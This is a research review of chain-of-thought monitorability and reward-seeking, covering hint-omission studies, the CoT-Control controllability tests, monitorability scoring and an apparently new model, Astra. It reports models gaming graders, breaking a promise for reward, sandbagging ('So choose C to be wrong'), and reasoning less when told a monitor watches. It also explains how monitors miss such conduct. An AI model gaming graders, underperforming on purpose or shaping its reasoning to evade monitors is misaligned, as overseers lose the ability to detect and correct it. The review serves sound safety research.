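Even a model with no such plan could be hard to correct. If it does whatever it thinks the grader will reward, a penalty for lying may teach it only that this grader penalizes lies. Højmark and colleagues cite their earlier work on training models not to scheme as preliminary support. In that work, the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

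### Other reasons for a high score

A model might write what its grader likes because it is motivated by the score. It might instead be trying to work out what the person who set the task wants, and treating signs of grading as evidence of that. Or it might have become skilled at producing answers that pass, without any idea of a grader. These three explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

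| Explanation | If the model learns that the grader and the user disagree | If it believes nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| It aims for a high score | It follows the grader | Its aim no longer tells it what to do |
| It guesses what the task-setter wants | It follows whoever it thinks set the task | It keeps trying to guess |
| It has become skilled at the task | It carries on as before | It carries on as before |

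Skill alone doesn't explain the results on o3 or gpt-oss-120b very well, because a model with no concept of a grader shouldn't change its quotation marks after reading about one. But skill could exaggerate the trend. A later checkpoint might absorb the documents more thoroughly, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. A preference for the grader that it had always held would then show more clearly. The steady gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, since the models had little preference among them to exaggerate. Højmark and colleagues examined both possibilities and several others, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

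It is harder to rule out that the model is guessing what the task-setter wants. A short Python problem with no surrounding conversation looks like a training exercise, and a model might reasonably think that whoever set the exercise also wrote the grader. In one attempt at such a problem, the late o3 checkpoint decided that the situation resembled reinforcement learning and used the quotation marks that its grader supposedly preferred. It recalled that preference but not the leadership's opposite one, so in that attempt, at least, it wasn't knowingly choosing the grader over its developer.

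The broken promise fits this explanation less well, because the model recalled the leadership's demand for honesty before acting against it. One could still argue that the model took the grader as a better guide to what OpenAI really wanted than anything its leaders had supposedly said, much as people in large organisations judge which targets count. But a model that reasons this way will break a promise whenever doing so appears to be rewarded, and its developers would presumably object whatever the motive.

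Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how several motives can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, and how the reward reinforces whichever one was at work in that attempt. Developers sometimes try to influence which motive that is. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, hoping it will learn to follow instructions rather than chase scores. Puria points out that this might instead strengthen the score-chasing and tie it to the settings where it was rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, a question researchers have mostly argued about qualitatively.

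Puria's main example is removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data, which might make the model think about graders less. Current models that chase scores tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, but they may take more account of what people mean when they think a person is judging. If they could no longer tell the two situations apart, they might keep taking instructions literally, because that still earns reward, and start doing so in their work for people. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but offers it as a reason not to remove the knowledge blindly.

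## Whether hidden reasoning is written for a reader

A model that thinks about its grader while writing an answer could also think about a reader while writing its reasoning, and shape the reasoning for that reader even if nobody grades it. Reasoning can also mislead in much the same way when the model has no reader in mind. For example, a multiple-choice question might come with a note that a professor favours option A, and the model might answer A without mentioning the note in its reasoning.

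| Why the reasoning leaves out the note | Example | How a researcher could test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits an influence | The note tips a close decision towards A, but the reasoning discusses only the subject | Remove the note and see whether the answer changes |
| The model composes the reasoning after settling on an answer | The network has in effect chosen A at the start, and the reasoning then finds fault with B, C and D | Remove or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
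| The model follows habits from public text | Worked solutions in textbooks don't mention tips from professors, so the model's reasoning doesn't either | Change the training text and see whether the reasoning changes |
| The model expects someone to read the reasoning | The model suspects that a monitor is checking whether it relied on the note | Change what the model believes about its readers |

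A model presents its reasoning deliberately only if it expects a reader. The same words could fit all four explanations, and several may apply at once, so nobody can tell them apart just by reading the text.

### Influences the model leaves out

The best-known evidence that a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer comes from an April 2025 Anthropic study, which is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in an average of 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

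When Claude didn't acknowledge the hint, its reasoning was on average about 1.4 times as long as when it did, so it wasn't leaving the hint out simply to save words. The longer reasoning often went through the options one by one in a roundabout way. A reader would probably have found this more convincing than a short answer. But Anthropic varied the hints, not what Claude believed about its readers, so the result doesn't show that Claude was trying to convince anyone.

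A more recent result suggests that a model's reasoning can omit an influence even when the model isn't trying to hide it. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, health questions came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's public answers, however, cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model trying to conceal the patient's influence would be unlikely to mention the opinion in its answer.

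### Reasoning that comes after the answer

A researcher can test whether a piece of reasoning c affected the answer by comparing p(y | x, c), the probability of the answer after that reasoning, with the probability of the same answer when the model writes no reasoning. If the two are 0.96 and 0.95, the model would very likely have given the same answer without the reasoning. If they are 0.96 and 0.20, something in the text made the answer more likely, though perhaps not the argument it appears to make.

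There is less published evidence on how often this happens than on omission. On the science questions in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, fewer than half of the chains of thought contained a passage that measurably changed the answer. The rest were not necessarily written after the model had settled on its answer, because if two passages contain the same useful step, removing either one may change nothing.

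Newer models could write more of their reasoning after they have already reached an answer, because they can solve more problems without writing any. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the difficulty at which a model solves half of competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It measured difficulty by how long a person would need to solve the problem. OpenAI reports AISI's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

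So when Astra writes out a solution to a twenty-minute problem, it may be working through the problem in the text or explaining an answer it had already reached. It may rely on the text even if it could solve the problem without it, just as people who can add two numbers in their heads sometimes still rely on what they write down.

### Habits from other text

Models first learn to write from human text, and their reasoning can inherit its conventions. In the Olmo-3-32B experiments, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting version made it less likely to disclose its cheating, even though no grader had judged its reasoning. An inherited style can therefore look much like concealment.

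Reinforcement learning can also make the reasoning less like ordinary prose. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has had unusual access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, described it on a podcast. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), recounts that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became much more common during training. Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. In one case, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of some mathematics, and the model then continued with the problem.

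The shorthand in the model's hidden reasoning is some of the best evidence that such reasoning isn't generally written for a reader, since a writer trying to impress or reassure a monitor would presumably be clearer. Schoen's explanation is that the model develops shorthand, as people do in notes on their phones, because nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English. The model seems to distinguish its notes from its public message. It often uses "craft" when it turns to the message, as in "let's craft message to final".

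AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and contains more phrases with no clear meaning, though people can generally still follow it. This shorthand makes monitoring harder, but it is nearly the opposite of text polished for a reader.

### Scoring what a reader can learn

Since the same text can have several causes, OpenAI's researchers mostly measure something simpler, which is whether a monitor can predict what the model did. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper behind OpenAI's suite of tests, define the score that Xiong and colleagues also used:

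monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The monitorability score multiplies the two rates, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that is right about 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts scores 0.98 however common cheating is. F1, a common measure that combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are correct, changes with the number of cheats. If 5,000 of 10,000 attempts are cheats, this monitor's F1 is 0.99. If only 100 are cheats, it raises 99 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its F1 falls to about 0.66, although it is no worse at telling cheats from honest attempts.

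The suite contains three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the reasoning.
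- **Outcome-property tests** check whether the monitor can predict a fact about the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, for instance, the model must have cheated.

Intervention tests are the most similar to Anthropic's hint study, but they have to allow for chance. Suppose a model chooses A in 20 of 100 attempts without a hint and in 70 of 100 with one. The hint must account for at least 50 of those 70 answers, but no one can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore compare groups of attempts. They also tell the monitor that every attempt included the hint, even when it didn't, so that the monitor has to rely on what the model wrote.

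In one intervention test, the prompt warned the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One chain of thought included "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another attempt, the model gave a wrong answer without a remark like this, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the mistake was deliberate.

Most of the leading models were fairly monitorable, but not perfectly. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only actions and answers, and a monitor that read everything did best. Monitorability was generally quite low when the monitor had only actions or short chains of thought to read. The tests also detected the damage in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately put under pressure from a grader.

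Guan and colleagues also found that monitorability improved substantially in many of the tests when they asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

Hidden reasoning could be written for a reader even when a monitor scores highly at catching cheating from it. If a model announced its cheating because it expected a reader to value candour, the monitor would catch the cheating and its score would rise.

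### Whether a model can shape its reasoning

A model can write its reasoning for a reader only if it can control what it writes in that reasoning. In early 2026, the leading models seemed very bad at this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a word central to the problem. Controllability is the share of chains of thought that obey the instruction.

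Across 13 models, the share of instructions about how to write their reasoning that models followed ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.4%. The models had usually understood the instruction, and they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued anyway. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the researchers' summary of the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its answers but only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning.

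Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning, harder problems and more reinforcement learning all reduced it. A small Olmo 3 model's controllability fell more than tenfold as it learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. OpenAI saw these results as good news for monitoring, but acknowledged that obeying a rule about capital letters is only a rough proxy for hiding a motive.

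The low scores may have been easy to change. METR (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on sets of about 240 examples in which the model followed instructions about its own reasoning. Average controllability on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a developer could easily include 240 such examples in training by accident.

The March results also left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before CoT-Control existed and has far more control than the models tested. Cheng reported in October that it scored higher than any model then current, and that even weaker Gemini models tend to have more control than OpenAI's. Control evidently depends on how a company trains its models as well as on their size.

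Astra then broke the pattern of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. AISI measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own tests, though control still declined as the reasoning got longer.

In one example, OpenAI gave the models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction and reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Its reasoning was entirely a presentation, because the user had asked for one and the text had no visible connection with the answer.

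### Telling a model that someone is reading

A model that can shape its reasoning may not do so unprompted. The most direct test is to tell a model that it has a reader and see what changes. In the March experiments, this had a small effect, raising controllability by up to four percentage points. Those models were also following explicit instructions about their reasoning, so the result is little evidence of what they would do without such instructions.

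OpenAI found a larger effect in Astra. The test was a hacking exercise containing a honeypot, a planted target that the model wasn't supposed to attack. Astra seldom attacked the honeypot by choice, so OpenAI instructed it to. When Astra wasn't told about any monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra also wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

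This is the best evidence so far of a model changing its reasoning because it expects the reasoning to be read. It also has an innocent interpretation, since a model ordered to attack something and then told exactly what a monitor can and can't see might reasonably take this as a request to be discreet.

A second test found no such effect. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made little difference to how often the monitor caught the deliberate errors. The monitor's catch rate dropped below 11% only when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. When Sol was given the same instruction, the monitor still caught nearly all of its deliberate errors.

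Reading the actions as well helps much less here, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. OpenAI's production monitor, which reads everything, caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on these questions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports similar research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

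Models can also suspect they have an audience without being told. Apollo Research found that, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, Astra remarked on being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. But the models made these remarks openly in their reasoning, and a model can suspect that its behaviour is being tested without suspecting that someone is reading its reasoning.

None of these experiments tested a model that had been told its reasoning was private, and none compared reasoning that was only read with reasoning that affected the reward. The "no mention" results are therefore hard to interpret, because a model may assume by default that someone is reading. Telling it so would then change nothing, even if it wrote all its reasoning for that reader. A better experiment would give the same tasks to three copies of a model, one that believes its reasoning is private,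 one that believes it is read, and one that believes it is graded. Further training on invented documents, the method used to study reward-seeking, might convince the copies more effectively than a sentence in the prompt.

Another result counts against the idea that Astra routinely withholds information it could easily reveal. On impossible programming tasks, OpenAI asked Astra to make its reasoning either more or less monitorable. The monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked for less monitorable reasoning, but no more than usual when OpenAI asked for more monitorable reasoning. Astra may have lacked information about what would help the monitor, or it may have had nothing more to report.

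### Grading, capability or architecture

Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability for most lengths of reasoning, even without any pressure to evade monitors. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter and sometimes empty chains of thought. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more, but in two others, including the health questions with a patient's opinion, Astra was still harder to monitor.

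Shorter reasoning can lower a monitor's average detection rate even if the model is no less candid. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct when the reasoning is long and 30% when it is short. If a model writes long reasoning 80% of the time, the monitor catches 78% overall. If its successor writes long reasoning 40% of the time, the monitor catches 54%, even though the successor is just as candid at any given length.

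A model may write less because it needs to write less. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found in November that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( − average of log p(next token | earlier text) )

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. Developers have spent years trying to reduce perplexity because models with lower perplexity are generally more capable.

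This part of the trend can't come from grading, because the initial training on text has no grader. According to draganover, the link also appears across 25 models with downloadable weights. In the same post, draganover estimates that, without visible reasoning, one of OpenAI's internal models can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (plausibly 15 to 50), and that models might manage hour-long tasks in 2027 if the trend continues.

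Astra improved more than the trend would predict. OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which makes the model look fairly typical. When draganover left Astra out, Astra's score on one benchmark was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score on another was about 8 standard deviations above.

Architecture is a likely cause of the extra improvement. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which can pass its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before writing the next token. Looping partly removes the need to write a result down before an early layer can use it. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

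OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in Astra's controllability. This is compatible with the November study, which linked controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. A loop could let Astra think more without writing but have little effect on how well it controls what it writes.

Grading is hardest to rule out as a cause of that control. OpenAI is fairly confident that no grader put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but it also found that Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. Something in that stage must have encouraged it, perhaps practice at following instructions, as METR's experiment suggests, or spillover from rewards on the answer. OpenAI says the rise is correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, and is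 still investigating the cause.

The most reassuring result comes from tasks for which Astra needs to write out its reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing ordinary programming, using problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. However, the monitor was set up to look for this kind of secret, and its success depended on Astra still needing to write. If the next model can solve the same problems without writing anything, the monitor will have nothing to detect, even if graders are kept away from the model's reasoning.
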